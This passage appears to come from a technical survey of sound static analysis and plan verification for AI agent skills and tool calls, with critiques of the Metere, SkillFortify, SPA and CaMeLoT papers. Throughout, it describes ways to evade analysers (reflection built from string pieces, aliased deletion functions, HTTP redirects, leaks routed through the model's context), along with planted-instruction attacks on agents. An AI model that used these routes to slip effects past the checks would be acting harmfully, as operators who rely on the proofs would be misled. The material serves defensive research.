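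"Secrets do not influence outputs" is harder to prove because it depends on how runs compare with each other. If a tool reads a password and prints "5", that run alone does not show whether the password affected the result. A violation is a pair of runs in which changing the password changes the output. Researchers call this property noninterference, and they call properties that depend on comparing runs hyperproperties.

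*Sound Symbolic Execution via Abstract Interpretation and its Application to Security* (Tiraboschi, Rezk and Rival, 2023) uses a common definition of noninterference. If two runs of a program start with the same public values and both finish, they must end with the same public values, whatever secret values they started with. The definition leaves out one kind of leak, in which a program runs forever for some secrets and stops for others.

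Noninterference is hard for agents to satisfy. If a secret enters the model's prompt, an analysis that assumes the model may return anything must also assume that all the model's later output depends on the secret.

### Proving secrecy and finding leaks

In one of the programs that Tiraboschi and colleagues analyse, a condition depends on a secret, but both branches do the same thing:

```python
if secret > 0:
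    y = 5
else:
    y = 5
```

The program is secure because `y` is always 5. A dependence analysis, which computes the variables that might differ between the two runs, raises a false alarm here. It marks `y` as possibly different because the secret determines which assignment runs.

Symbolic execution handles this program better. It runs the code on symbols instead of actual inputs, follows each branch separately and records the conditions that lead there. To compare two runs, it uses the same symbol for a public input in both and a different symbol for the secret in each. Two branches per run give four combinations, and `y` is 5 in both runs in all four. An automatic solver can confirm this, which proves the program secure.

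Dependence analysis has the advantage over symbolic execution when a program has loops. If a loop can run any number of times, symbolic execution can follow only some of the passes. Ordinary symbolic execution tools stop at a set bound and ignore longer runs, so they are unsound. A dependence analysis can cover all the passes at once, and it proves the program secure if nothing secret affects the loop's test or its public variables.

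The paper combines the two methods. The combined analysis follows pairs of runs symbolically up to the bound, then replaces every variable the loop may change with new unknowns that cover all the remaining passes. A variable gets one unknown shared by both runs if the dependence analysis proves it is the same in both, and two otherwise. Interval or polyhedral analysis then adds numerical facts, which can rule out some branches. In one example, a loop always leaves the secret positive, so a later test for a positive number always succeeds.

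A flag records whether the analysis has made any such replacement. If it has made none and the solver finds two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs, those runs really exist, and the solver supplies their values. For one insecure program, both runs start with `i` = 0. The secret is 0 in one and −1 in the other, and they end with `i` = 0 and `i` = 1. That pair proves the leak, so a reviewer doesn't have to check whether the alarm is false.

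Tiraboschi and colleagues tested a prototype on eight small programs, five secure and three insecure. The dependence analysis alone proved one of the secure programs secure, as did a sound version of symbolic execution without abstract domains. The full combination proved all five secure and found actual pairs of runs that demonstrate two of the three leaks. For the third, which has a loop of 100 passes, it raised only an alarm, because any bound below 100 forces a replacement. The researchers chose programs that are difficult for this kind of analysis, written in a language that has only assignments, tests and loops. The experiment is evidence that the combination works, but not that it can handle real agent code, which has strings, libraries and network calls.

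### What the proof assumes

The theorem relates the analyser's result to a mathematical model of the program, so the model has to match what the machine does. Even `a + b` is difficult to model in Python. It adds two integers, but if a class defines a method named `__add__`, the same expression runs that method, which could send an email. According to Monat and colleagues, Mopsa treats the expression as ordinary addition only if the operands are integers without such methods. An analyser that skipped this check could be sound for its own model of Python and still miss what a real Python program does.

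Libraries are a second source of error. If the code of `upload` is missing, the designer must supply a summary such as "network send". The summary becomes wrong if a later version of the library also writes a log file. By default, Mopsa assumes that an unknown C function changes neither its arguments nor any global variable. It prints a warning whenever it makes such an assumption, so that the user can check it.

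The proof also depends on the environment. The repaired upload tool is safe only if nobody replaces a folder with a link between the check and the write. The machine must also run the same code that the analyser checked. Urban and Miné report that in aviation, a proof about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is also certified.

A proof also doesn't establish that the policy is adequate. If the operator forbids one hostile server but allows a public website where anyone can post text, the analyser may correctly approve a script that publishes customer records on that website.

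The last assumption is that the analyser is correct. Researchers usually prove soundness on paper, and Urban and Miné acknowledge that the proof may contain errors and the implementation may contain bugs. For one analyser, Verasco, the developers had a proof assistant check their proofs, which took a lot of effort.

Aircraft engineers reduce these risks by using tools that check one another's assumptions. Frama-C proves that individual C functions meet their specifications, assuming the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, preserves the program's behaviour if the source has no undefined operations. Astrée checks the whole program for such errors, and CompCert then extends the results to the compiled code.

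### Code that appears only at run time

Many agent frameworks let the model choose a function by name:

```python
def run_step(step, data):
    module = importlib.import_module(step["module"])
    action = getattr(module, step["function"])
    return action(data)
```

The first line of the body is a dynamic import, which loads a module whose name is known only at run time. The second uses reflection to look up a function by name. If the model supplies `os` and `system`, the third line runs `data` as a shell command. Python's `eval` goes further and runs any expression it receives as text.

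A sound analyser must assign top to this call, because the function could have any effect, and must assume that the call may have changed every variable within its reach. Python also allows running code to replace library functions. The call could replace `os.path.realpath` with a function that always returns an approved path, in which case the file proof for the repaired upload tool would no longer hold for any code that runs later in the same process.

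The alternative is to treat the call as doing nothing. The analyser then reports an empty set of effects, and the script appears to comply with any policy. This is common practice, according to *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto by Livshits and colleagues. A practical analyser may assume that `eval` has no effect unless it can determine the text in advance. The manifesto says that analysers avoid top because it makes the results too vague to use, and because the enormous summaries it produces often make the analysis too slow.

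Native code causes the same problem. Many Python packages contain compiled C, and an analyser that supports only Python can detect a call to that code but can't analyse what the code does. Mopsa can analyse Python and C together if the C source is available.

The developer of `run_step` can help the analyser by listing the permitted functions:

```python
ACTIONS = {"resize": resize_image, "rename": rename_image}

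def run_step(step, data):
    action = ACTIONS[step["function"]]
    return action(data)
```

Any other name now stops the tool with an error. As long as no other code changes the list, the analyser follows two functions and joins their effects.

### Aircraft software and Python

Astrée shows how well sound analysis can work in good conditions. Urban and Miné report that it checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, such as invalid memory accesses, with very few false alarms. Its designers built the abstract domains for embedded control software, which typically reserves all its memory in advance, avoids recursion and contains nothing like `eval`. The policy is also the same for every program, because the C standard already defines the errors.

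Agent code has few of these advantages. Mopsa is one of the few analysers that aim at soundness for Python. In 2024 it won the software-systems category of an annual verification competition. For Python, Monat and colleagues say it checks for uncaught exceptions, which would find some development bugs. Checking a policy about network access or file paths would need additional abstract domains and summaries of the libraries that agents use.

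Research on security analysers has mostly concerned languages other than Python. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviews 246 analysers from papers published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 99 handle C or C++, 86 handle Java, and only 6 handle Python. Formal proofs appear in 19 of the 246 papers, and 8 of these concern soundness. That count might differ under the usual meaning of soundness, because the survey uses a stricter one that rules out both false alarms and missed violations.

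### The case for unsound tools, and the reply

*In Defense of Soundiness* says its authors knew of no realistic whole-program analyser without deliberate unsound choices. This seems to contradict Astrée's record. The term "whole-program" may explain the difference. Smaragdakis, a co-author, limits it in his slides to analyses that model the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. Embedded control software mostly does without a heap. He also explains that many papers still contain soundness proofs because the proofs apply to a limited language, without the dynamic features of the full one.

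"In Defense of Soundiness: A Manifesto" proposes the word "soundy" for an analyser that covers most of a language soundly but leaves out a few features known to experts. It argues that such analysers are still useful in practice, because code editors, bug finders and security analyses can tolerate some unsoundness. But it asks researchers to list the features they leave out and to measure the consequences, because calling an analysis "sound except for `eval`" means little if most of the programs it examines use `eval`.

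Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2015) describe their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer*, as the first systematic attempt to document and evaluate one analyser's unsound choices. Papers on security analysers often disclose much less. Hermann and colleagues found that 147 of the 246 papers they examined discuss no limitations, and only 21 mention dynamic features as a limitation.

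In slides for practitioners, Chapman says the claim that soundness doesn't matter comes from vendors of unsound tools. In his experience, the first months with a sound tool are depressing, but programmers eventually learn to write code that passes and come to trust the results. Meyer considers soundness essential because a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, but he accepts gaps for features that a tool cannot handle yet.

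For agents, the better choice depends on who wrote the code. Developers who forget to limit a retry loop have no reason to hide it inside `eval`, so a soundy tool will miss few bugs of that kind. But someone who writes a malicious skill wants to avoid detection, and can use a published list of ignored features to decide where to put the harmful code. The manifesto's tolerance for unsound security analysis is much less convincing when the code may be malicious.

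An operator can also refuse any script that uses features the analyser does not model. The analysis can then be sound for all the scripts that remain. A search for the word `eval` is not enough to enforce such a rule, because a script can build the name from pieces and find the function by reflection:

`getattr(builtins, "ev" + "al")`

The rule must therefore also cover reflection with names that the analyser cannot determine. How disruptive the rule is depends on how many non-malicious scripts use these features. The manifesto describes them as nearly ubiquitous in large programs, but skill scripts are often short, so a much smaller share may use them.

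### Policies about what the user wanted

Suppose Ana asks an agent to free some space by deleting last year's reports, and Ben asks his agent which of last year's reports mention refunds. In both cases the model writes the same line:

```python
shutil.rmtree("reports/2025")
```

Suppose an agent runs the same line of code for two users, Ana and Ben, and the line deletes a folder. Ana asked for the deletion and Ben did not. An analyser that receives only the code and a fixed policy must return the same answer for both users, so it is wrong about one of them. A more precise abstract domain cannot help, because the two cases differ only in what the user asked for, which is not part of the program.

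Meyer argues more generally that soundness has no meaning until somebody has decided which outcomes count as violations. Meyer's example is a traveller whose bank blocks a legitimate card payment abroad. The bank would see this as a false alarm from its fraud check, while the customer would see it as a failure of the card.

An agent system can make that decision separately for each request. Before Ben's agent acts, a person or a program could turn his question into a policy such as "read files in `reports` and change nothing". The analyser can then prove that the deletion breaks the policy. The proof does not cover the translation from question to policy, which may be wrong, especially if a language model does it.

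A rule about where data comes from can sometimes substitute for a definition of what the user intends. An operator may not be able to define which emails a user wants to send, but can require every recipient's address to come from the user's message and not from a web page the agent has read. An analyser can check that rule by tracking where each address came from. If the user mentioned two people, the rule would still allow an email to the wrong one.

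## Proving that a skill's scripts stay within declared permissions

A skill's author can supply a policy with the scripts. In the format that Metere works with, each skill has a manifest, a signed file that lists the kinds of effect the skill needs. Once the operator accepts the list, an analyser can check the scripts against it. Metere combines this analysis with two checks on the model's tool calls and claims to prove that the skill never goes beyond its list. The approach is sensible, but the main theorem is false as stated, and the released code does much less than the theory describes.

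### Capabilities and the manifest

Metere's earlier paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), requires five fields in the manifest: a secrecy label, a set of capabilities, the signer, a version number and a verification level. A capability is the name of one kind of effect, from a fixed vocabulary. For example, `fs.read` stands for reading a file, `net.egress` for sending a network request and `spawn.proc` for starting another program.

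The runtime is the part of the harness that loads skills and carries out tool calls. It must refuse any call whose capability is missing from the manifest, and it needs an explicit decision before an irreversible call. How often it asks a person depends on the verification level, which can be unverified, declared, tested or formal. The formal level requires a machine-checkable proof. The earlier paper gave no way to produce one, and the later paper tries to provide a way.

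At the formal level, the runtime stops asking a person about irreversible calls of the listed kinds. A wrong proof is worse than no proof because it removes this human check.

The property to prove is capability containment. During a session, the runtime keeps a trace of every tool call the model requests and every effect the skill's scripts produce. Let D be the set of capabilities in the manifest, and let C(τ) be the set of capabilities that appear in the trace τ. The skill exhibits containment in that session if

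C(τ) ⊆ D

A skill's manifest must list every permission the skill uses, though it may also list others. Because the scripts are fixed text, an analyser can bound their effects before the run. The model can generate any request, but it can act only through tool calls, each of which the runtime can intercept.

### Analysing the scripts

Metere applies abstract interpretation to the scripts, using sets of effects as in the analysis of the upload tool. Each effect pairs a capability with a summary of its argument. The summary is a regular expression for a path, a host pattern for a network target and an interval for a number. For example, the pair (`net.egress`, `*.example.com`) represents a request to any host under example.com. The analysis uses widening to handle loops.

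The main transfer functions are:

| Code in the script | What the analyser adds |
|---|---|
| `open(p, 'w')` | An irreversible file write, with the summary of `p` |
| `requests.get(u)` | A network request, with the summary of `u` |
| `eval`, `exec` or reflection | Top, for the whole program |
| Starting another program | Top, unless the program is one of the skill's own analysed scripts, in which case its effects |

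The last two rules are strict. A script that runs `git status` gets top, so the skill can't reach the formal level, even though the command only prints information. Metere accepts this strictness, arguing that well-curated skills rarely use reflection and that a skill built to run arbitrary code should not have the formal level anyway.

In the paper's worked example, a Python script fetches a web page from a host under example.com, saves it in a cache folder and reads it back for a summary. The manifest lists the network request and the cache read, but the analysis also finds the cache write, so the operator has to extend the manifest or change the script. The mismatch is accidental. Scripts change while their manifests stay the same, and Metere describes this kind of mismatch as the most common thing the analysis catches, without giving a count.

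Two of the rules need repair before they are sound and useful. The paper orders effect sets by plain inclusion, so a manifest entry for `*.example.com` does not cover a request to `api.example.com`, because the two pairs are different elements. The check has to test whether the manifest's pattern covers the requested one.

The rule for `requests.get` has a more serious fault because the function follows redirects by default. A server under example.com can redirect the request to any other host, and the library then sends a second request there. A sound rule must return "any host" unless the script turns redirects off. The fault resembles the one with `..` in file paths, where the rule described the path's text correctly but not the location the script would access.

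### Checking the model's tool calls

The script analysis does not cover the tool calls that the model requests. For these, Metere gives the runtime's dispatch function, which carries out tool calls, a refinement type. This is an ordinary type with a condition attached:

dispatch : {e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ D} → Result

An envelope e is the model's request for a tool call, and cap(e) is the capability the call needs. The type checker rejects any runtime code that could pass e to `dispatch` without establishing that cap(e) is in D.

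Metere describes an unlisted call as a compile-time error, but the model's request does not exist at compile time. The type checker can prove that the runtime always tests a request before dispatching it, though the test itself must still run on every call. This proof is useful because it prevents a later change to the runtime from accidentally bypassing the test.

A third layer uses bounded model checking, which searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length for a violation. Here a violation is a change in the outside world without a matching approved call in the runtime's log. The search covers sessions of up to about 100 calls, which is typically how many the runtime buffers before comparing its log with the effects it has observed. Longer sessions depend on that comparison, which can expose an unrecorded email only after it has been sent.

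### Where the composition theorem fails

A short example refutes the composition theorem, under which a skill that passes all three layers has capability containment in every session, provided the runtime makes its comparisons.

Suppose a skill's manifest lists only `fs.read`. The model reads a file in which an attacker has planted instructions and then requests a network call. The gate refuses the call, and no data leaves the machine. But the definition of containment counts refused requests, so containment fails because `net.egress` is in the trace and not in D, even though every layer worked.

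Metere assumes that the model may request anything, so every skill whose manifest omits a capability has a session in which an unlisted capability appears in the trace. The theorem therefore holds only for skills that list the entire vocabulary. No unlisted call reaches the outside system, but it does not follow, as the proof claims, that an unlisted capability never appears in the trace.

The obvious fix is to count only the effects that actually happen, which makes the argument much better. The gate then stops the model's unlisted calls, and the analysis bounds what the scripts do once they run. Both are necessary because a script that the model starts with a permitted call can send its own network requests without going through the gate.

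Even the repaired theorem needs another condition. If the manifest lists `spawn.proc`, the gate lets the model start any program, including `curl` to upload a file. The script analysis does not cover that command, because the model wrote it and it is not in the skill's scripts. Data can therefore leave the machine even if the manifest does not list `net.egress`. Taneja and Weber's recordings suggest that such commands are common in practice. The theorem would have to assign top to a model's call to `spawn.proc`, as the script analyser does.

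### What a list of names permits

In the formal definitions, D is a set of names without arguments, and the gate checks only the name. A manifest that lists `fs.read` therefore lets the model read the user's private keys as well as a project's notes. The worked example includes hosts and paths in its manifest, which suggests that Metere intends operators to do so, but the containment property does not cover them. If a manifest contains only names, the analyser's host patterns and path summaries cannot affect the result.

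The same omission undermines a claim about leaks. Metere calculates that an attacker who controls the model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per tool call, or about 1.6 bits for a manifest with two capabilities. The calculation counts only which capability the model chose, or whether the gate refused. But a network request also includes an address, and 1,000 hexadecimal characters in that address can carry 4,000 bits of a secret.

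Two skills can leak data together even when each stays within its own manifest. Suppose one skill lists only `fs.read` and another only `net.egress`. The model can read a customer list with the first and send it to a stranger with the second. Metere lists leaks between cooperating skills among the attacks that the design eliminates, because no skill acquires another's capabilities. But this attack doesn't require either skill to acquire the other's capabilities, because the data passes through the model's context. Preventing it requires a rule about where data may go.

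### Evidence that the runtime checks again

A skill that passes all three layers comes with four evidence files. They hold the script analyser's effect summaries, the type checker's result, the search problem with the solver's answer, and a signed statement that ties the other three to the manifest. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which the producer of a program supplies a proof of its safety and the user's machine checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

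Metere's runtime instead repeats most of the original work when it loads the skill. It verifies the signatures, reanalyses the scripts, rechecks the gate and repeats the search. If a step fails, the skill drops to the declared level and the runtime logs the reason.

This protects the operator against a producer who invents results and against someone who changes a script after signing. It does not protect against effects that the analyser overlooks, because the second analysis uses the same rules and overlooks them too.

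### What the released code does

Metere has released an implementation whose default version needs no solver, type checker or outside analyser. It replaces each of the three methods with something simpler:

| Layer | Theory | Default code |
|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | Abstract interpretation with a rule for each construct | Regular expressions for Python, shell and JavaScript |
| Gate | Refinement type | A run-time check that throws an error |
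| Search | Solver, about 100 calls | Trying every sequence |

The change to the script analysis matters most. Consider a script that deletes a file under another name:

```python
from os import remove as tidy
tidy("reports/2025.csv")
```

An abstract interpreter works out that `tidy` is `os.remove`, but a regular expression that looks for `os.remove(` finds no match in this script. Whether the released scanner misses the script depends on its exact patterns, but the soundness theorem gives no reason to expect the scanner to catch it. The theorem's proof covers the program construct by construct, and a text scanner doesn't work with those constructs. A scanner could still be sound if it returned top for every line it did not recognise, but the paper describes doing this only for `eval` and similar features, not for all unrecognised code.

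The run-time gate is a reasonable substitute, since the theory needs a run-time test anyway. But the user loses the proof that no part of the runtime bypasses the gate.

Trying every sequence is possible only for short sessions. Metere considers it feasible for up to 10 capabilities and 8 calls. Each call has 11 possibilities, the 10 capabilities and "not listed", so there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 214 million. The worked example has three capabilities and a horizon of 100 calls, which gives 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, roughly 10⁶⁰, too many for any computer to try. The paper reports a successful search of that length in a few seconds, but credits it to the solver Z3, which the default code leaves out.

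A shorter search might be enough, because if the gate judges each call independently of earlier ones, any fault would show up in a sequence of one call. But such a search tests the gate, not the skill. The code identifies each search only by the capability list and the length, so two skills with the same list get the same search, whatever their scripts do.

As evidence that the code works, Metere offers 53 unit tests, all of which pass, and a demonstration skill. The tests check, for instance, that the patterns match their intended targets and that the runtime rejects altered evidence files. The paper does not report how often the scanner misses undeclared effects or rejects compliant scripts.

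### A coarser model with a benchmark

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, a tool with a similar aim, and measures how often it is right. The work is a response to a wave of malicious skills in early 2026. The firm Koi Security found 341 of them among 2,857 skills on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Bhardwaj therefore assumes a strong attacker, who can publish skills with false manifests, alter skills in transit and change registry entries, but cannot forge signatures.

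SkillFortify's abstract domain covers eight resources, including files, the network, environment variables and the shell. Each resource has one of four levels:

none ⊑ read ⊑ write ⊑ admin

A summary assigns one of four levels to each of eight resources, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible summaries. The join of two summaries takes the higher level for each resource. The domain does not record paths or hosts, so it cannot distinguish a skill that reads one document from a skill that reads everything.

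The transfer functions set permission levels based on features of the text. A web address raises the network level to at least "read", and a method such as POST raises it to "write". A reference to an environment variable raises the environment level to "read", and a shell command raises the shell level to "write". No rule lowers a level, so a second pass through a loop adds nothing and one pass over the text is enough. The skill passes if no inferred level exceeds the declared one.

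One sample skill, `env-helper`, declares only that it reads environment variables, which often contain passwords. Its code posts all of them to an outside server. The rules infer "write" for the network, which the manifest does not include, so the skill correctly fails the check.

According to the soundness theorem, a skill that passes never accesses a resource above its declared level. Bhardwaj limits this guarantee to the operations that the tool extracts from the text. The theorem does not cover commands that a script builds from fragments while it runs. A malicious author can exploit this exception, just as they can exploit the features that a soundy tool ignores.

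The proof also has a gap for operations that the tool does extract. Suppose a skill's only command is `./tidy`, a program that deletes files. The rule raises shell access to "write" and leaves file access at "none". The proof shows that running a command is shell access at the "write" level, but it does not cover what the command does to files. A skill that declares only shell access would therefore pass and then delete files, contrary to the theorem. Metere's rule avoids this error by assigning top to unknown programs.

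"Read" is not a harmless level for the network either. A plain request for a web page can carry a password in its address.

### What the benchmark measured

The benchmark has 270 malicious skills and 270 benign ones, in three formats. A program generated them all, with one main type of attack in each malicious skill. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the malicious skills (93%) and none of the benign ones.

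Twelve of the 20 attacks it missed were based on names. It found none of the 8 skills that took the name of a company's private skill, and only 4 of the 8 whose names imitated that of a popular skill. No analysis of a skill's own text can recognise these attacks without a list of other skills' names. The other 8 misses were spread over five types of attack.

These results are weak evidence for the abstract interpretation, because a catalogue of regular expressions found all 250 skills by itself. Bhardwaj expected another rule, which looks for encoded data together with network access, to find more. It fired 44 times, always on a skill that the patterns had already flagged. Bhardwaj reports this as a missed target.

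The benchmark was also an easy test for the catalogue, because Bhardwaj derived both the detection patterns and the benchmark's attacks from the same reports of malicious skills. The generator produced benign skills that stay within their declared capabilities, whereas real skills often start other programs and contact servers for good reasons. Bhardwaj calls this the main doubt about the result. Bhardwaj also did not run competing scanners on the same skills.

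In one passage, Bhardwaj mistakenly credits soundness for the absence of false alarms. Soundness limits what an analysis can miss, as Bhardwaj correctly explains later in the paper. The analysis raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, so the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to 1.4%. At that rate, checking 1,000 skills of which 10 are malicious would produce about 14 false alarms and 9 correct ones. The data are therefore compatible with a precision of only about 40%, even if real skills resembled the generated ones.

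SkillFortify also takes capabilities into account when skills depend on other skills. It translates the version requirements into a logical formula, excludes every version that needs a capability the operator has not allowed, and uses a solver to find a compatible combination of versions. For artificial sets of 1,000 skills, this took a median of 27 milliseconds. The result is reliable only if the capability sets are accurate.

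The tool gives each skill a trust score between 0 and 1 and labels it "formally verified" if the score is at least 0.75. The static analysis makes up 30% of the score, and the rest comes from the author's identity, the skill's popularity and its past record. A skill with full marks for those three needs only 0.17 out of 1 on the analysis to earn the label, so the label does not guarantee that the analysis found no problems.

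## Checking the plans a model writes before any tool is called

A skill's scripts are fixed before the run, but the model usually chooses its tool calls one at a time, and each choice can depend on what earlier calls returned. An analyser therefore has no complete program of tool calls to read in advance. Some designs have the model write the whole sequence first, as a plan in a small language, based on the user's request and a list of tools. An analyser checks the plan, and a deterministic interpreter then executes it.

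Finishing the plan before any tool runs also gives some protection against planted instructions, because text in an email or a web page cannot add a step to the plan. The text can still change the values that the steps use, such as the address a message is sent to.

### What the plan language leaves out

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a well-known Google DeepMind design that uses two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and returns data in a fixed format, but it has no tools. The interpreter calls the tools and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function inspects the arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call. CaMeL therefore checks its policies while the plan runs, and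 later systems also check the plan beforehand.

Plan languages omit most of the features that force a sound analyser to return top. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses plans with only six kinds of step: call a tool, ask the quarantined model, retrieve a stored result, display something, branch, and loop over a list. A step's arguments can contain variables, their fields and fixed values, but no arithmetic or functions. A plan has no `eval` or reflection, and only a tool call can affect the outside world. Every loop runs over a list, so the planner cannot write one that retries until the model returns a stop signal.

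The remaining uncertainty is in the tools. If one of them runs any shell command it receives, and the plan takes that command from an email, the analyser again returns top. The design also excludes some tasks. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the planner cannot write the steps, because they are in an email it has not seen.

### Following trust through a plan

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her latest email and send the summary to the reply address given in it, or to her if it gives none. The model writes this plan, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

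```python
email = read_latest_email()
info = ask_reader("Summarise this and find a reply address", email)
if info.has_address:
    to = info.address
else:
    to = "ana@example.com"
send_email(to, info.summary)
```

The operator's policy requires every email recipient to be trusted. The analyser uses two labels, ordered trusted ⊑ untrusted, so the join of two labels is untrusted if either label is.

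Ana's own address is trusted because it comes from her request. The email is untrusted because anyone can send her one, and `info` inherits that label because the quarantined model computed it from the email. In the first branch, `to` is therefore untrusted, and in the second it is trusted. Where the branches meet, the analyser joins the two labels:

untrusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted

The call to `send_email` breaks the policy, so the analyser rejects the plan before the agent has read the email. A check during the run could be based on which branch had executed, and could still allow a message to Ana's own address.

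Assignments are not the only way for untrusted data to have influence. Suppose the plan chooses between two fixed addresses:

```python
if info.is_complaint:
    to = "complaints@example.com"
else:
    to = "sales@example.com"
```

Neither address comes from the email, so an analyser that follows only assignments labels `to` as trusted. But whoever wrote the email decides which department receives the message. This is an implicit flow, in which data affects a value by determining which branch runs.

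To catch it, the analyser keeps one more label, usually called the program-counter label or pc, for the decisions that led to the current line. The pc starts as trusted. When the analyser enters a branch, it joins the pc with the condition's label, then joins the result into the labels of everything the branch assigns or calls.

| Position in the plan | Label of the address text | pc | Label of `to` |
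|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | trusted | untrusted | untrusted |
| Second branch | trusted | untrusted | untrusted |
| After the branches meet | – | trusted | untrusted |

After the branches meet, the pc goes back to trusted because the next line runs in either case, but `to` stays untrusted. If a branch contained a call that deletes a file, the analyser would treat that call as untrusted too, even if the plan hard-coded the file's name. If both branches assigned the same address, the rule would raise the same kind of false alarm as the dependence analysis of secrets did.

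SPA applies this rule, but variables set inside a branch do not exist after it. The plan would have to call `send_email` once in each branch, so SPA never needs the join in the last row. It also tracks secrecy. Each value has a pair of labels (c, i), where c is its secrecy and i its trustworthiness, and a value computed from two others gets

(c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

The result is as secret as its more secret input and as trustworthy as its less trustworthy one. The formula has a meet on the right because Girrens and Wang put the most trusted label at the top of the order, the reverse of the example above.

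### The labels as an abstract domain

This label analysis is abstract interpretation over a finite lattice. The summary at each line is a table that gives every variable a label, and the analyser compares and joins tables entry by entry. The rules for assignments and tool calls are the transfer functions. As with sets of effects, loops need no widening, because a label can change only from trusted to untrusted. SPA needs only one pass through a loop because nothing set in one pass carries over to the next.

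Unlike an interval, the label "trusted" does not limit what a value can be, since the same address text could come from Ana or from a stranger. Once the analysis includes the pc, the label means that if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, a trusted value is the same in both. This is noninterference again, applied to trust instead of secrecy. A soundness proof would have to compare runs, and Girrens and Wang give the rules as an algorithm without such a proof.

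### How many tasks the label check costs

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments where researchers can plant attacks. GPT-5.4 nano wrote the plans. Without the label check, the agent completed 53.0% of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs. With the check, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell to 29.0%. About 53% of all runs ended because the check rejected the plan, typically because a tool's output went into a call that required more trusted data.

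In this experiment, the label check prevented four attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The result probably understates the check's value, because the attacks mainly plant instructions, and writing the plan first already stops those. A false bank account number in an invoice would test the labels better, because a correct plan could still pay money into that account.

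SPA blocks some harmless actions because it sets one trust requirement for a whole tool, not for each argument. If `send_email` requires trusted data, SPA blocks sending Ana a summary of an untrusted email, even to her own address. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument, and explicit checks that can raise a value's trust level. Asking Ana to confirm the address could be such a check.

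SPA also keeps labels between requests. Suppose Ana saves an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday asks the agent to pay it. The planner receives a description of the saved data but not the data itself, so instructions hidden in the invoice cannot affect the new plan. The invoice keeps its original label when the plan retrieves it, so the check can block payment to an account number from an untrusted source.

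To test this, the researchers split each AgentDojo task into two to five requests. The label check lowered task success from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. Without the label check, hiding stored data from the planner lowered task success only from 65.9% to 62.5%.

### Rules about the order of calls

CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL plan before its first tool call. It turns the plan into a transition system, a graph of positions in the plan and possible moves between them. Each position records which tool the plan calls there, which tools it has already called, and whether each argument is trusted. The graph leaves out the conditions, so either branch of an `if` is possible and a loop may repeat or end at any pass. The existing model checker nuXmv then searches the graph for violations.

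The policies are formulas in computation tree logic. In this logic, AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". Two of the rules concern a security team's agent, which can cut a computer off from the network:

- AG(isolate computer → approval already requested)
- AG(create ticket → AF(resolve ticket or escalate it))

The first formula is a safety property, and the second is a liveness property. A check of single calls cannot express the second, because no single call shows that a ticket will stay open. If a formula fails, nuXmv returns a path that violates it, and CaMeLoT sends the model a description of this path and prompts it to repair the plan.

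The graph includes every path the real plan can take, so a proof about all paths also holds for the plan. A proof that *some* path exists may not, and CaMeLoT also uses formulas of this kind. In one banking task, the agent must check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. The formula for this task requires that a password change remain possible after the check. If the plan changes the password only under a condition that can never be true, the graph still contains a path through that branch, so the plan passes even though it will never change the password.

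Nikolaou and colleagues first compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks and with plans from Claude Haiku 4.5. They could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies in advance, while most of the others depend on facts known only during the run. For 22 tasks, the plan did not do what the user wanted under either system. The other 75 divide as follows:

| | CaMeL allows | CaMeL blocks |
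|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT allows | 42 | 9 |
| CaMeLoT blocks | 7 | 17 |

CaMeLoT blocked 24 of the 75 tasks (32%), all of them harmless. In normal use, CaMeL's own checks also run on every plan that CaMeLoT accepts, and only 42 tasks would pass both. This test ran with almost all repairs switched off, so more tasks might pass with repairs on.

A second experiment used seven rules about the order and content of calls, with one handwritten unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL cannot naturally express, so the experiment shows that CaMeLoT's logic can express such rules but doesn't measure how often CaMeLoT would catch real mistakes.

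### Contracts, progress and an executor that can leave the plan

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, check plans with a solver. Soteria represents a plan as a set of states with conditional moves between them, and gives every tool a contract. The contract has a precondition, which the arguments must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result will satisfy. For each state s, the verifier builds a formula Σ(s) that contains everything known there. Before a call to tool a under condition g, it must prove

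Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ

where Pₐ is the tool's precondition for these arguments. After the call, it adds the postcondition to the formula. Where paths meet, it combines their formulas with "or", so it loses no information, unlike a join of intervals. The plans contain no cycles, so the formulas do not need widening. This is solver-based program verification and not abstract interpretation with a fixed domain.

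The progress check looks for states that the plan can never reach and for states where it could get stuck. If the possible moves from a state have conditions g₁ to gₙ, the verifier must prove

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

For example, a plan fails the check if it has one move for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old, but none for bookings exactly 24 hours old.

To check policies, the verifier adds a log of tool calls to its own copy of the plan. Under one airline policy, an agent may cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of it. Soteria rejects a plan that looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it, because the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights.

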